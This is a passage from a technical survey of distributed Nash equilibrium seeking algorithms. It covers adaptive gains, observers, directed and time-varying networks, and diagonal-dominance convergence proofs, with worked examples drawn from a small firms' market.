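|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.19 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The guarantees in the table use L and ℓ separately. At g = 25 the guarantee is fairly tight, unlike GRANE's for the same game with c = 1/25, because the flow has no step limit. However, both rates in the table level off at μ/N = 2/3, a third of the full-information rate, because strong coupling ties each firm's output to its neighbours' estimates of it.

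Gadjov and Pavel's other remedy speeds up only the guesses and leaves the coupling on each player's own decision unchanged. The guesses then stay close to the true decisions, so this coupling term nearly vanishes and the flow approaches full-information play. For the firms, full-information play has a rate of 2. In the unconstrained case, the proof covers every speed-up factor above

N√N(θ + μ)(θ + λ_N)/(μλ₂),

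where λ_N is the largest Laplacian eigenvalue. This is about 146 for the firms. In the eight-firm game, a factor of 200 restored convergence on the ring.

### Separating fast estimates from slow decisions

Ye and Hu had already used the difference in speed, but without coupling the decisions themselves. Written in terms of costs, their rule is ẋᵢ = −δ∇ᵢJᵢ(zᵢ), with a small δ > 0 and an optional constant factor for each player. Each player's estimates follow its neighbours' estimates and actual decisions.

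Ye and Hu prove that play converges when decisions change slowly enough, because it then stays close to full-information gradient play. Their proof uses a weighted sum of a Lyapunov function for gradient play and a quadratic function of the estimation error. The first part falls at a rate proportional to δ, and the second at a rate that does not depend on δ. Changing decisions disturb the estimates, but only in proportion to δ, so the sum falls along every trajectory when δ is small enough.

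The argument assumes only that gradient play itself converges, so it also covers games with several equilibria. Ye and Hu prove local exponential convergence to any interior equilibrium where the curvature of each player's objective in its own decision exceeds the combined effect of the other players' decisions on that player's gradient. For strongly monotone games without constraints, each bounded set of starting points has some δ that works for the whole set. If the gradients are also globally Lipschitz, a single δ works from every starting point.

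On the firms' path with unit link weights, this scheme converges near the equilibrium for δ below about 0.63. Above that, the outputs oscillate with growing amplitude. Ye and Hu's players compute their gradients entirely from estimates, including one of their own decision that reaches them through their neighbours, so each firm reacts to a delayed version of its own output. Gadjov and Pavel's flow uses each firm's actual output, and on this path it converges for any ratio of gradient to coupling strength.

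The same separation works in discrete time. *Distributed equilibrium seeking in aggregative games* (Carnevale, Fabiani and colleagues, 2025) treats reconstructing an aggregate as the fast part and updating the decisions as the slow part. It proves linear convergence with a constant step size for strongly monotone games with local constraints.

### Coupling gains that tune themselves

All these remedies require choosing a gain or a speed ratio using μ, the Lipschitz constants and λ₂. No single player knows these constants, and they can change when players join or leave. Adaptive gains avoid the problem by growing for as long as neighbours' estimates differ.

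Bianchi and Grammatico extend such a scheme, which De Persis and Grammatico proposed in 2019, to games with shared constraints. Without shared constraints, each player i computes its disagreement with its neighbours, ρᵢ = Σⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ), and adjusts its own gain kᵢ:

k̇ᵢ = γᵢ‖ρᵢ‖².

The coupling term in player i's velocity becomes −Σⱼ(kᵢρᵢ − kⱼρⱼ), with both sums running over its neighbours. Each player can choose any γᵢ > 0 and any initial gain without coordinating with the others.

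The convergence proof adds a term for the gains to the squared distance:

V = ½‖z − z*‖² + Σᵢ(kᵢ − k*)²/(2γᵢ).

The number k* is any gain that would be large enough if all players used it. It appears only in the proof, so nobody has to know it. When we differentiate V, the coupling contributes −Σᵢkᵢ‖ρᵢ‖² and the gains contribute Σᵢ(kᵢ − k*)‖ρᵢ‖². The actual gains cancel, leaving −k*Σᵢ‖ρᵢ‖², as if every player had used k* all along. The earlier argument then shows that V̇ is at most a negative constant times ‖z − z*‖², provided that

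k*λ₂² > (L + ℓ)²/(4μ) + ℓ.

V never increases, so the gains stay bounded. The gains also never decrease, so they converge to finite values. The estimates converge to z*. This argument doesn't give an exponential rate, because the part of V that depends on the gains need not shrink to zero.

The scheme also needs more communication. A player must send ρᵢ, which depends on its neighbours' estimates. Bianchi and Grammatico note that communication delays therefore occur twice. A discrete-time version would need two exchanges per round.

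*Adaptive Approaches for Fully Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Networked Games* (2019) applies the idea to the speed ratio in schemes like Ye and Hu's. It presents a node-based version and an edge-based version, which adapts the weights on the network's links.

### Players with limited speed or momentum

So far, each player has been a single integrator, meaning that it sets the velocity of its decision directly. Real machines have limits on their inputs. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games in Systems with Bounded Control Inputs* (2019) handles these limits with saturated gradient play, in which each player caps its response to the gradient. Under the paper's assumptions, the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable when players have full information. The paper also develops a version with estimates and treats players with second-order dynamics.

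A vehicle controls its acceleration rather than its velocity, so a simple model is the double integrator ẋᵢ = vᵢ, v̇ᵢ = uᵢ, where uᵢ is the control input. Using the negative gradient as the acceleration does not work, because a single vehicle with cost ½x² would follow ẍ = −x and oscillate around zero forever.

Bianchi and Grammatico (2020), in *A continuous-time distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking algorithm over networks*, solve this by steering a predicted position instead, ζᵢ = xᵢ + hᵢvᵢ. This is where the vehicle would be after a time hᵢ > 0 at its current velocity. They set

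uᵢ = (ũᵢ − vᵢ)/hᵢ,

which makes ζ̇ᵢ = vᵢ + hᵢuᵢ = ũᵢ. The prediction now behaves like a single integrator, so the players can run the earlier algorithm on their predictions and exchange estimates of those instead of positions. The actual position follows through ẋᵢ = (ζᵢ − xᵢ)/hᵢ. In the one-vehicle example with h = 1, the input becomes −x − 2v. The added friction stops the oscillation.

Bianchi and Grammatico prove that, under strong monotonicity, Lipschitz continuity and a large enough coupling gain, the positions converge to an equilibrium and the velocities to zero, even with shared constraints. In their example, five robots minimise costs that depend on their positions while staying close enough to their neighbours to communicate.

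The theorem assumes that players have no individual constraints. Bianchi and Grammatico suggest treating any such constraints as shared ones, which the vehicles then satisfy only in the long run. But if a vehicle's position and prediction both start inside a convex set, projecting the prediction's velocity keeps the prediction inside, and the position also stays inside because it is always a weighted average of its starting value and past predictions.

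Bianchi and Grammatico's 2019 paper extends the approach to chains of more than two integrators. The chains can differ between players and between coordinates of one player. Many nonlinear machines take this form after feedback linearisation, which uses a control law to cancel known nonlinear terms. A quadrotor, for example, becomes a combination of double and triple integrators.

### Observers that reconstruct every player's state

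In the flows above, estimation and decision-making affect each other, so one proof has to cover both. *Distributed Omniscient Observers for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cao and Yin, 2026) separates the two. Its observers let each agent reconstruct the full state of all agents, such as their positions and velocities, without knowing the others' control inputs.

Agent i has linear dynamics ẋᵢ = Aᵢxᵢ + Bᵢuᵢ and measures yᵢ = Cᵢxᵢ. Here xᵢ is its whole physical state. Cao and Yin assume that:

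- each agent's dynamics are detectable, meaning that any part of the state that the measurements do not reveal dies out by itself;
- all control inputs stay bounded;
- the communication network is undirected and connected.

Each agent runs a model of the whole group and corrects it using its own input, its own measurements and its neighbours' estimates. Ordinary averaging would always lag behind an agent that keeps moving, so the observer adds a second correction that depends only on the direction of the disagreement. This correction does not fade as the estimates approach agreement, so with a large enough gain it can overcome any bounded unknown input. The gains of both corrections adapt in the same way as the coupling gains above. Cao and Yin prove that all estimates converge to the true states and that the gains stay bounded.

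A second theorem covers identical agents, most of which can measure only their output relative to their neighbours' outputs. At least one agent must know its own absolute output. This suits a group of vehicles in which only a few receive satellite positioning.

For equilibrium seeking, the estimation error then acts as a disturbance that dies out. If single-integrator players without constraints follow their gradients using these estimates, and e is the size of all their estimation errors together, the distance to the equilibrium changes at a rate of at most

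−μ‖x − x*‖ + ℓe.

The distance tends to zero when e does, with no condition on λ₂ beyond connectivity. The observer and the seeking rule are not fully separate, because the observer's guarantee holds only if the seeking rule keeps the inputs bounded. Each agent also needs a model of all agents' dynamics.

With measurement noise, the estimates never agree exactly, so the adaptive gains keep growing. Cao and Yin add a term that makes the gains decay over time. This keeps both the gains and the errors bounded, but the errors no longer go to zero.

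### Players that do not know their own dynamics

*Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a dynamic model. Each player has linear dynamics with unknown matrices, and its decision is the system's output, such as a drone's position. Outside disturbances also act on each player. These can be constant pushes or regular oscillations of unknown size, but the matrices that generate them are known.

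The costs are quadratic and strictly convex in each player's own decision. Each player may have linear equality constraints, and the network is undirected and connected. Wang and colleagues assume that the players' joint optimality conditions have exactly one solution, rather than assuming strong monotonicity.

Players do not know their equilibrium decisions in advance, so they cannot measure how far they are from them. Instead, each player computes an error signal from its gradient at its current estimates plus a correction for its constraints. The players are at the equilibrium if their estimates are correct, their errors are zero and their constraints hold. This turns equilibrium seeking into output regulation, a standard control problem in which a controller drives an error to zero despite disturbances.

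The controller combines this error signal with averaging of estimates, an internal copy of the disturbance model and a stabilising feedback law. The players find the feedback law by recording inputs and states in advance and solving a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices. They do not have to identify the unknown dynamics first, and the recorded data may be noisy.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the program has a solution, the closed loop is stable and the decisions converge to the equilibrium. Whether this guarantee applies therefore depends on the recorded data, and noisier data can leave the program without a solution. Wang and colleagues also extend the method to a class of nonlinear systems with constant disturbances, and test it in simulations of drone networks and a formation of rotary-wing aircraft.

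## One-way and changing communication networks

The discrete-time proofs so far have relied on a doubly stochastic mixing matrix or on two-way links, but real links are often one-way. *Nash equilibrium seeking under partial-decision information over directed communication networks* (Bianchi and Grammatico, 2020) gives the example of wireless devices that transmit at different power levels, so that one device can send to another but not receive from it. Links can also appear and disappear while the players are seeking the equilibrium.

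### Rows are easy, columns are hard

Players on a one-way network can choose row-stochastic weights without coordinating, because each player sets the weights it gives to the messages it receives and can make them sum to one. A column of W contains the weights that the others give to one player's messages, and that player may not know who receives them. If players know how many others are listening, they can make the columns sum to one by scaling what they send. Bianchi and Grammatico consider this impractical when players broadcast without knowing who is in range, or when links can fail.

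Suppose firm 1 sends messages to firms 2 and 3, firm 2 sends to firm 3, and firm 3 sends to firm 1. If each firm gives equal weight to its own vector and every vector it receives, W has rows (1/2, 0, 1/2), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The columns sum to 4/3, 5/6 and 5/6, so firm 1 has too much influence. Doubly stochastic weights exist for this network, such as those with rows (1/3, 0, 2/3), (1/3, 2/3, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). But they require firm 1 to give firm 3's messages exactly as much weight as firms 2 and 3 together give to firm 1's, and firm 1 cannot learn firm 2's weight directly because it receives no messages from firm 2.

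With the equal weights, averaging can move the firms further from the equilibrium. Suppose their entries for firm 2's output are 4, 3 and 3, while the equilibrium value is 2. The errors are 2, 1 and 1, and their squares sum to 6. One round of averaging turns the errors into 1.5, 1.5 and 1.33, whose squares sum to 6.28. The direct contraction proof relied on averaging never increasing the Euclidean distance to the equilibrium, which is not true here.

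### A distance that averaging always reduces

The remedy is to measure distance differently. If the network is strongly connected and every player gives its own vector some weight, there is exactly one vector q of positive numbers that sum to one and satisfy

qᵀW = qᵀ.

The vector q is the left Perron–Frobenius eigenvector of W. If players only averaged their estimates, all the estimates would converge to the q-weighted mean of their starting values, so qᵢ is the weight of player i's starting value in the limit. For the firms' one-way network, q = (4/9, 2/9, 3/9). For a doubly stochastic W, every qᵢ is 1/N.

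Define the q-weighted squared length of a state as Σᵢ qᵢ‖zᵢ‖². Averaging never increases it. The squared length is convex, so player i's averaged vector satisfies

‖Σⱼ wᵢⱼzⱼ‖² ≤ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ‖zⱼ‖².

Multiplying this by qᵢ and summing over all players gives ‖zⱼ‖² the coefficient Σᵢ qᵢwᵢⱼ on the right, which equals qⱼ by the definition of q. In the example, the weighted squared error falls from 2.33 to 2.09.

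Equality holds only if each player already agrees with everyone it listens to, which on a strongly connected network means that all players agree. Averaging therefore strictly reduces any disagreement around the weighted mean. Bianchi and Grammatico prove that averaging multiplies this disagreement by at most σ̄ < 1, the second largest singular value of the matrix with entries wᵢⱼ√(qᵢ/qⱼ). For the firms, σ̄ ≈ 0.544.

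### Dividing the gradients by q

The new norm creates a problem for the gradient step because strong monotonicity of F is defined with the ordinary inner product, which weights all players equally. In the q-weighted inner product, player i's term is multiplied by qᵢ, and the weighted sum can be negative even if the ordinary sum is positive. For the three firms, this can happen if one firm's weight is more than about 34 times another's.

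Bianchi and Grammatico solve this by dividing each player's gradient by its weight:

xᵢ(k+1) = projᵢ(ẑᵢᵢ − (α/qᵢ)∇ᵢJᵢ(ẑᵢ)).

Everything else in the algorithm stays the same. On the firms' network, firm 2 has half as much influence as firm 1, so it takes steps twice as large for the same gradient.

Let z̄ = Σᵢ qᵢzᵢ be the weighted mean, which averaging leaves unchanged. When all players hold z̄, the q-weighted inner product between their distance from the equilibrium and the change in the divided gradients is

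Σᵢ qᵢ⟨z̄ᵢ − xᵢ*, (Fᵢ(z̄) − Fᵢ(x*))/qᵢ⟩ = ⟨z̄ − x*, F(z̄) − F(x*)⟩ ≥ μ‖z̄ − x*‖².

The weights cancel, so one norm now gives both contraction of the disagreement and strong monotonicity on the consensus subspace. The weights don't change the projection, because it acts on each player's own decision separately and scaling the distance doesn't change the nearest point of Ωᵢ.

The remaining terms follow the pattern of the matrix M_α from the direct contraction proof. If q_min is the smallest entry of q, the same bounds hold with σ̄ in place of σ, 1/q_min in place of N and α/q_min in place of α. So if α is small enough, the distance to the equilibrium in the weighted norm shrinks by a constant factor in every round. For the firms, this allows α up to about 0.013. Bianchi and Grammatico estimate several terms more loosely, and their published condition allows α up to about 0.0033.

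### Why the division is not essential

The proof depends on the division, but every resting point of the algorithm is an equilibrium even without it. The earlier argument for this required only that each row of W sum to one. Each player must satisfy its own fixed-point equation, and multiplying its gradient by a positive number does not change the solutions.

In distributed optimisation, by contrast, omitting the division would make the agents' weighted mean move along the gradient of the q-weighted sum of costs, and the agents would converge to the minimiser of the wrong function.

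In a game on a fixed network, even the convergence proof does not need the division. It can weight player i's entry for player j by qᵢ/qⱼ instead of qᵢ. For any j, the extra factor 1/qⱼ is the same for all players, so averaging still shrinks the disagreement by σ̄. A player's entry for its own decision has weight qᵢ/qᵢ = 1, so the gradient terms add up to the ordinary inner product without being divided. The rest of the argument still holds, so the original algorithm, with one small step size for all players, also converges linearly whenever F is strongly monotone and Lipschitz.

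For continuous time, *Nash Equilibrium Seeking Over Directed Graphs* (2020) presents what it describes as the first exponentially convergent method for general directed networks.

### Computing q during play

The divided algorithm requires each player to know its own weight qᵢ, which depends on the whole network, but players can compute it while they play. Player i keeps a second vector with N entries, which starts with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere. In every round, the players average these vectors with the same weights wᵢⱼ. All the vectors converge geometrically to q, and player i uses the ith entry of its current vector in place of qᵢ. That entry is never zero, because each player always gives its own vector some weight.

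The firms' estimates settle quickly:

| Averaging rounds | Firm 1's estimate of q₁ | Firm 2's estimate of q₂ | Firm 3's estimate of q₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.431 | 0.208 | 0.315 |
| 5 | 0.445 | 0.221 | 0.334 |
| Limit | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.333 |

While the estimates of q are still wrong, the distance to the equilibrium may grow. Bianchi and Grammatico bound this effect by adding a term to each round's contraction factor, proportional to the error in q. The term tends to zero, so the guaranteed long-run rate is as close as desired to the rate with known q.

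A fixed α must still satisfy a condition that involves σ̄, μ and the Lipschitz constant, which the players may not know. The players need none of these constants if they use steps αₖ that shrink to zero but have an infinite sum. For small αₖ, each round multiplies the weighted distance by at most about 1 − cαₖ, where c is positive and unknown, and the product of these factors tends to zero exactly when the sum of the steps is infinite. The squares of the steps need not have a finite sum, unlike in the early gossip methods. However, shrinking steps lose the linear rate, and with steps of 1/(k+1) the bound falls only like a power of k.

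Bianchi and Grammatico tested these versions on a market with 20 firms and a random one-way network. The theoretical limit on the fixed step was α ≈ 0.00003. Player i's step is α/qᵢ and its weight in the mean is qᵢ, so the weighted mean moves by α times the gradient, only about 0.1% of the way to the firms' best responses in each round. Both fixed-step versions still converged, and did so much faster, when the step was 400 times the limit. Even shrinking steps of 1/(k+1) gave faster convergence than the fixed step at the limit.

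### Changing networks with balanced weights

Changing links cause little difficulty if the network is connected in every round and its weights are always doubly stochastic. Every round then preserves the same ordinary mean and reduces disagreement in the same Euclidean norm. If every mixing factor is at most some σ < 1, the bound with M_α holds in each round, regardless of the order in which the networks appear. Bianchi and Grammatico state their linear convergence theorem for this case. For example, the three firms could form a path with a different firm in the middle each round. With Metropolis weights, the mixing factor is always 2/3, so the earlier step limit of 0.0377 still applies.

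In a directed network with balanced weights, the total weight each player gives to the messages it receives equals the total weight that others give to its messages. A one-way ring with equal weights is balanced because each player listens to one other player and has one listener.

The rows and columns of a balanced network's graph Laplacian Δ all sum to zero, so although Δ is not symmetric, its symmetric part, (Δ + Δᵀ)/2, is the Laplacian of an undirected network. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing to ⟨z, Δz⟩, so the disagreement penalty works as before, with λ₂ taken from the symmetric part. On a one-way ring of the three firms with unit weights, λ₂ is 1.5, compared with 1 on the two-way path, and the permitted gradient weight c rises from 0.084 to 0.125.

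Bianchi and Grammatico use this augmented-map argument to prove linear convergence on switching balanced networks. In their simulation mentioned earlier, the algorithm converged with a step 1,000 times the proven limit. The limit is this conservative largely for the same reason as GRANE's.

Players who know an upper bound on everyone's total weight can avoid part of this loss by choosing ε small enough that I − εΔ has no negative entries. Its rows and columns sum to one, so it is then a doubly stochastic mixing matrix, and the M_α argument applies.

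Nguyen, Nguyen and Nedić (2022), in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking over Time-Varying Directed Communication Networks*, point out that computing balanced weights is already demanding on a fixed directed network, and they consider it impractical when the links keep changing.

### One-way links that change every round

Nguyen and colleagues require only row-stochastic weights. Their algorithm is the original one without the division, and each player may choose its own step size. Because Wₖ changes from round to round, no single q works for all rounds. They replace it with a sequence of weight vectors πₖ that satisfy

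πₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ = πₖᵀ.

The ith entry of πₖ is the weight that player i's estimates in round k would have in the final agreement if the players only averaged from then on. It depends on all later networks, so the players cannot compute it in time to divide by it. The proof uses πₖ only to measure distance.

If every network is strongly connected and every positive weight is at least w, then each entry of πₖ is at least wᴺ/N. Averaging does not increase the weighted distance from the equilibrium when the old state is measured with πₖ and the new one with πₖ₊₁. It also reduces the squared disagreement by at least a fraction

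η = min(πₖ₊₁)w² / (max(πₖ)²DK).

D is the network's diameter, the number of links on the longest of the shortest paths between players. K is the largest number of these shortest paths that can share one link. On the firms' one-way network, D = 2, K = 3 and η ≈ 0.021, so the formula guarantees a 2% fall in the squared disagreement per round, while σ̄ gives a 70% fall. The worst-case value of η is wᴺ⁺²/(N(N−1)²), which Nguyen and colleagues call extremely pessimistic. For 20 players with w = 1/5, it is below 10⁻¹⁹. *AB/Push-Pull method for distributed optimization in time-varying directed networks* (2025) gives similarly explicit contraction constants for distributed optimisation.

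The proof of the convergence theorem in the 2022 version has a gap in the gradient step. The theorem assumes only that each player's cost is strongly convex in that player's own decision, with Lipschitz gradients. But when the proof compares the mean estimate with the equilibrium, it treats each player's gradient as if only that player's own decision had changed.

Even strong monotonicity of F would not close this gap. In the earlier two-player game with pseudo-gradient (μx + y, μy − x) and μ = 0.1, suppose that both players give weight 0.8 to player 1's vector and 0.2 to player 2's in some rounds, and swap these weights in the others. Their vectors agree after every averaging step, and the common vector then moves as in gradient play where one player's step size is four times the other's.

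With either set of weights alone, play spirals into the equilibrium for small α. The unequal steps stretch the spiral in the direction of the faster player's decision. If the players swap the weights after every quarter turn, each quarter turn takes play from the narrow side of one stretched spiral to its wide side, and the distance to the equilibrium grows by a factor of about 1.6. With α = 0.01, a quarter turn takes about 410 rounds. With a smaller α it takes more rounds, but the distance still grows, so for every small step size some sequence of networks makes play diverge.

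The norm with weights qᵢ/qⱼ does not help here, because the denominators also change from round to round. The proof works if F stays strongly monotone, with a common constant, after each player's part is multiplied by its weight in πₖ. For the three firms, this holds if every weight stays above some fixed number larger than 1/5. The smallest weight on their fixed one-way network is 2/9, just above 1/5.

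### What the simulations compare

Nguyen and colleagues ran their algorithm on a 20-firm market with a new random network in every round. With a step of 0.05, it needed an average of 673 rounds over 1,000 runs, while Bianchi and Grammatico's divided version needed 1,319. But Nguyen and colleagues scaled the divided version's steps so that the largest was 0.05 and the rest were smaller, which may explain much of the difference. The divided version also took about seven times as much computing time, because they computed the Perron–Frobenius eigenvector in every round.

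On fixed networks, the method needed 622 rounds on a one-way ring and 6,332 on a star, where every firm communicates only with a central one. The weighting rule is a more likely cause of the difference than the bottleneck at the star's centre, which is the explanation Nguyen and colleagues give. The rule divides the weight of every incoming message by twice the largest number of messages that any firm averages, so each firm gives a neighbour's vector a weight of only 0.025 on the star, compared with 0.25 on the ring. The bottleneck is a less likely cause because a message crosses the star in two rounds but may need 19 to travel round the ring.

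A changing random network needed 774 rounds and a fixed random one needed 2,455. Changing links may help by letting each firm hear directly from more of the others. *Geometric Convergence of Distributed Heavy-Ball Nash Equilibrium Algorithm over Time-Varying Digraphs* (2023), by the same three researchers, covers games without constraints and adds heavy-ball momentum, which carries part of the last change in a decision into the next one.

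### Networks that are connected only over time

The hardest case allows the network to be disconnected in every round. The usual condition is that the links from any B consecutive rounds together form a strongly connected network. For example, firms 1 and 2 might communicate in odd rounds and firms 2 and 3 in even rounds.

A bound for one round is then not enough. In an odd round, averaging cannot reduce a disagreement between firm 3 and the other two, so the mixing factor is one and the gradient step may increase the total error. A proof has to show that averaging over a whole window removes more disagreement than B gradient steps create. Nguyen and colleagues only sketch this extension. Their lower bound on the weights becomes wᴺᴮ/N, which is 1/2187 for the three firms with w = 1/3 and B = 2.

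In *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking Over Markovian Switching Communication Networks*, Fang, Wen and colleagues let the network switch at random between several candidates, with probabilities that depend on the current one. Only the union of the candidates has to be connected. They prove that the decisions can reach an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which is weaker than exact convergence. For aggregative games, where costs depend on a total or average of all decisions, *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Aggregative Games* develops separate algorithms for fixed and changing directed networks.

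### Private messages on changing networks

The privacy method in Chen and Ma's *Differentially Private Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking over Time-Varying Digraphs* also works on one-way networks that are connected only over time. Each player estimates only the average that its cost depends on. In every round, each player:

1. adds Laplace noise to its current estimate and divides the result equally between itself and its listeners;
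2. divides a second number, which starts at one, in the same way but without noise;
3. adds up the shares it receives, multiplies the noisy total by a weakening factor ρ between zero and one, and divides by its second number to estimate the average;
4. takes a projected gradient step at this estimate, with momentum, and adds the change in its own contribution to its weakened total.

This technique, called push-sum, uses the second number to correct for unequal influence. Suppose the three firms share their outputs of 3, 2 and 1 over their fixed one-way network, without noise or weakening. Their totals settle at 2, 4/3 and 8/3, and their second numbers at 1, 2/3 and 4/3. Dividing each firm's total by its second number gives 2, the correct average. The method does not require q, but each player must know how many listeners it currently has.

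Chen and Ma report that suppressing the noise with a shrinking ρ slows convergence. Stronger privacy requires noise that grows faster, so ρ must shrink faster, which worsens their estimate of the convergence rate. They claim that the decisions still converge exactly to the equilibrium with probability one while the total privacy loss stays finite.

Chen and Ma's proof does not support exact convergence. They assume that the step sizes have a finite sum, but the last part of their argument requires the sum to be infinite. With a finite sum, the players may stop before they reach the equilibrium.

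Longer steps would not solve the problem, because the weakening factor multiplies a player's whole estimate, including the correct part. As ρ tends to zero and the decisions settle, every player's estimate of the average also tends to zero. In the three-firm market, each firm would then act as if total output were zero and produce bᵢ/2, so the outputs would be (6, 5, 4) instead of (3, 2, 1) and the price would be −1. Weakening only the differences between the players' estimates would avoid this, because each player would keep its own estimate.

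Chen and Ma's simulations of power generators could hardly reveal the error, because the average enters each cost with a coefficient of only 0.001. In the test with six generators, replacing the average with zero moves the solution by about 0.08, while Chen and Ma count rounds only until the error falls below 0.5. The method took 64 rounds with six generators and 89 with 17. With ten generators, it took 65 rounds on both sparse and dense networks, as expected if the messages barely affect the decisions.

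## Convergence when each player's own decision matters most

The step-size limits in the earlier proofs depend on how well the network mixes the players' estimates, which no single player knows. *Nash equilibrium seeking over digraphs with row-stochastic matrices and network-independent step-sizes* (Nguyen, Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) replaces strong monotonicity with a different condition on the game. Each player can then work out a safe step size from its own cost function, regardless of the network.

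### Diagonal dominance

Suppose player i's cost is strongly convex in its own decision with constant μᵢ > 0, whatever the others decide. Let ℓᵢⱼ be the Lipschitz constant of player i's gradient with respect to player j's decision, which limits how fast that gradient changes when only player j moves. The game is block-diagonally dominant if every player i satisfies

μᵢ ≥ Σⱼ≠ᵢ ℓᵢⱼ.

When decisions are single numbers and gradients are linear, this condition requires the diagonal entry in each row of the Jacobian to be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. With three firms, each firm's row has a 3 on the diagonal and two 1s elsewhere, so the condition holds strictly because 3 > 1 + 1.

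Each player can check its own inequality using only its own cost function. But strong monotonicity depends on all the players' gradients together, and Nguyen and colleagues call monotonicity virtually impossible to verify in a distributed way.

Neither condition implies the other, as two games with linear gradients F(x) = Ax show:

| Rows of A | Diagonally dominant | Strongly monotone |
|---|---|---|
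| (1, −0.9) and (−9, 10) | Yes: 1 > 0.9 and 10 > 9 | No |
| (1, −5) and (5, 1) | No: 1 < 5 | Yes, with μ = 1 |

The first matrix comes from Nguyen and colleagues. For d = (2, 1), Ad = (1.1, −8) and dᵀAd = −5.8, so F is not even monotone. In the second game, the 5 and −5 cancel in the inner product, which equals ‖d‖².

The running example can also be strongly monotone without being diagonally dominant. With N such firms in one market, μ is still 2, but each row of the Jacobian has a 3 on the diagonal and N − 1 ones off it, so dominance fails once N exceeds 4. A large game can still be dominant if each player depends on only a few others or depends only weakly on the others.

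### What rescaling changes

The first game in the table fails to be monotone only because of how its costs are scaled. Dividing player 2's cost by 10 doesn't change either player's best decisions, but the rows become (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1), which makes F strongly monotone with μ = 0.1. Dominance doesn't depend on this scale, because the change divides both sides of player 2's inequality by 10.

If all the inequalities are strict, some rescaling of the costs makes F strongly monotone. *Small-Gain Nash* (2025) interprets Rosen's concavity condition as the existence of such a scaling and develops a related weighted test. But players on a network would first have to agree on the scaling, and the earlier proofs would still make their step sizes depend on the network.

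Strict dominance also rules out a second equilibrium. For linear gradients without constraints, this follows from the Levy–Desplanques theorem, which states that strictly diagonally dominant matrices are invertible. *Extremum Seeking Control* (2026) uses this theorem for players who share no information.

When the inequalities hold only with equality, there may be many equilibria or none. If F(x) = (x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁), every point with x₁ = x₂ is an equilibrium, but adding 1 to the first gradient leaves no equilibrium. Nguyen and colleagues therefore assume that at least one exists.

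### One round in the largest-error norm

Their algorithm adds a parameter γ between zero and one to the basic method. Player i computes the basic update from its averaged vector ẑᵢ, with its own step size αᵢ, but moves only part of the way from its old vector to the result:

zᵢⱼ(k+1) = γzᵢⱼ(k) + (1 − γ)ẑᵢⱼ for j ≠ i,

xᵢ(k+1) = γxᵢ(k) + (1 − γ)projᵢ(ẑᵢᵢ − αᵢ∇ᵢJᵢ(ẑᵢ)).

With γ = 0, this is the 2022 algorithm by Nguyen and two co-authors for changing one-way networks. The 2023 theorem covers a fixed, strongly connected network with row-stochastic weights, where every player gives its own vector some weight. Let ℓᵢᵢ be the Lipschitz constant of player i's gradient in its own decision. If the game is dominant, has Lipschitz gradients and has an equilibrium, and if

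0 < αᵢ < 1/ℓᵢᵢ for every player i,

then all estimate vectors converge to one common Nash equilibrium, from any starting point and for any γ strictly between zero and one.

The proof measures a state by its largest block, ‖z‖∞ = max ‖zᵢⱼ‖ over all i and j. Take two states, and let E be the distance between them in this norm. None of the three operations in a round can increase E:

1. **Averaging.** Each new block is a weighted average of blocks that concern the same player j. The difference between the two averages is at most the largest of the differences averaged, which is at most E. This requires only that the rows of W sum to one.
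2. **Gradient step.** This changes only the players' own decisions. For αᵢ < 1/ℓᵢᵢ, a gradient step on a strongly convex cost shrinks the difference in player i's own decision to at most (1 − αᵢμᵢ)E. The differences in its guesses add at most αᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ ℓᵢⱼE. The total is at most (1 − αᵢ(μᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ℓᵢⱼ))E, and dominance makes this at most E.
3. **Projection.** Each player projects its own decision separately, and projection never increases the distance between two points.

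The second step of the printed proof mistakenly takes the smaller of |1 − αᵢμᵢ| and |1 − αᵢℓᵢᵢ| instead of the larger. For αᵢ < 1/ℓᵢᵢ, the larger is 1 − αᵢμᵢ, so the result still holds.

Let A be the map that performs all three operations. It is nonexpansive, which means that it never increases the distance between two states.

### Why the players keep part of their old state

Repeatedly applying a nonexpansive map need not converge to a fixed point. For example, the map that sends x to −x preserves distances, but repeating it from any nonzero x alternates between x and −x forever. If each step goes only halfway to the new value, x reaches the fixed point at zero in one step.

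The Krasnosel'skii–Mann iteration generalises this remedy:

z(k+1) = γz(k) + (1 − γ)A(z(k)).

Cominetti, Soto and Vaisman (2012), in *On the rate of convergence of Krasnosel'skiĭ-Mann iterations*, report that Krasnosel'skii proved the convergence theorem for γ = 1/2 in uniformly convex spaces, where the unit ball has no flat parts, and that Ishikawa later extended it to general norms. Krasnosel'skii's version does not apply when each player's decision is a single number, because the unit ball of the largest-block norm is then a cube, which has flat faces. Nguyen and colleagues use a version from Borwein, Reich and Shafrir (1992), in *Krasnoselski-Mann Iterations in Normed Spaces*.

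The main step is to show that z(k) and A(z(k)) move together. If d is the distance from the starting state to the nearest fixed point of A, then

‖z(k) − A(z(k))‖∞ ≤ 2d / √(πkγ(1 − γ)).

Cominetti and colleagues proved the underlying estimate by relating the iteration to a random walk. Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues give the bound in this form in *Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Theory and Applications* (2023).

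The distance from z(k) to any fixed point of A never increases, so the states stay bounded and some subsequence converges to a limit z̄. The bound above tends to zero, so z̄ is a fixed point of A. The distance from z(k) to z̄ therefore never increases, and it tends to zero along the subsequence, so the whole sequence converges to z̄. By the earlier argument about resting points, all players hold the same Nash equilibrium at z̄.

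### Why the network does not limit the step

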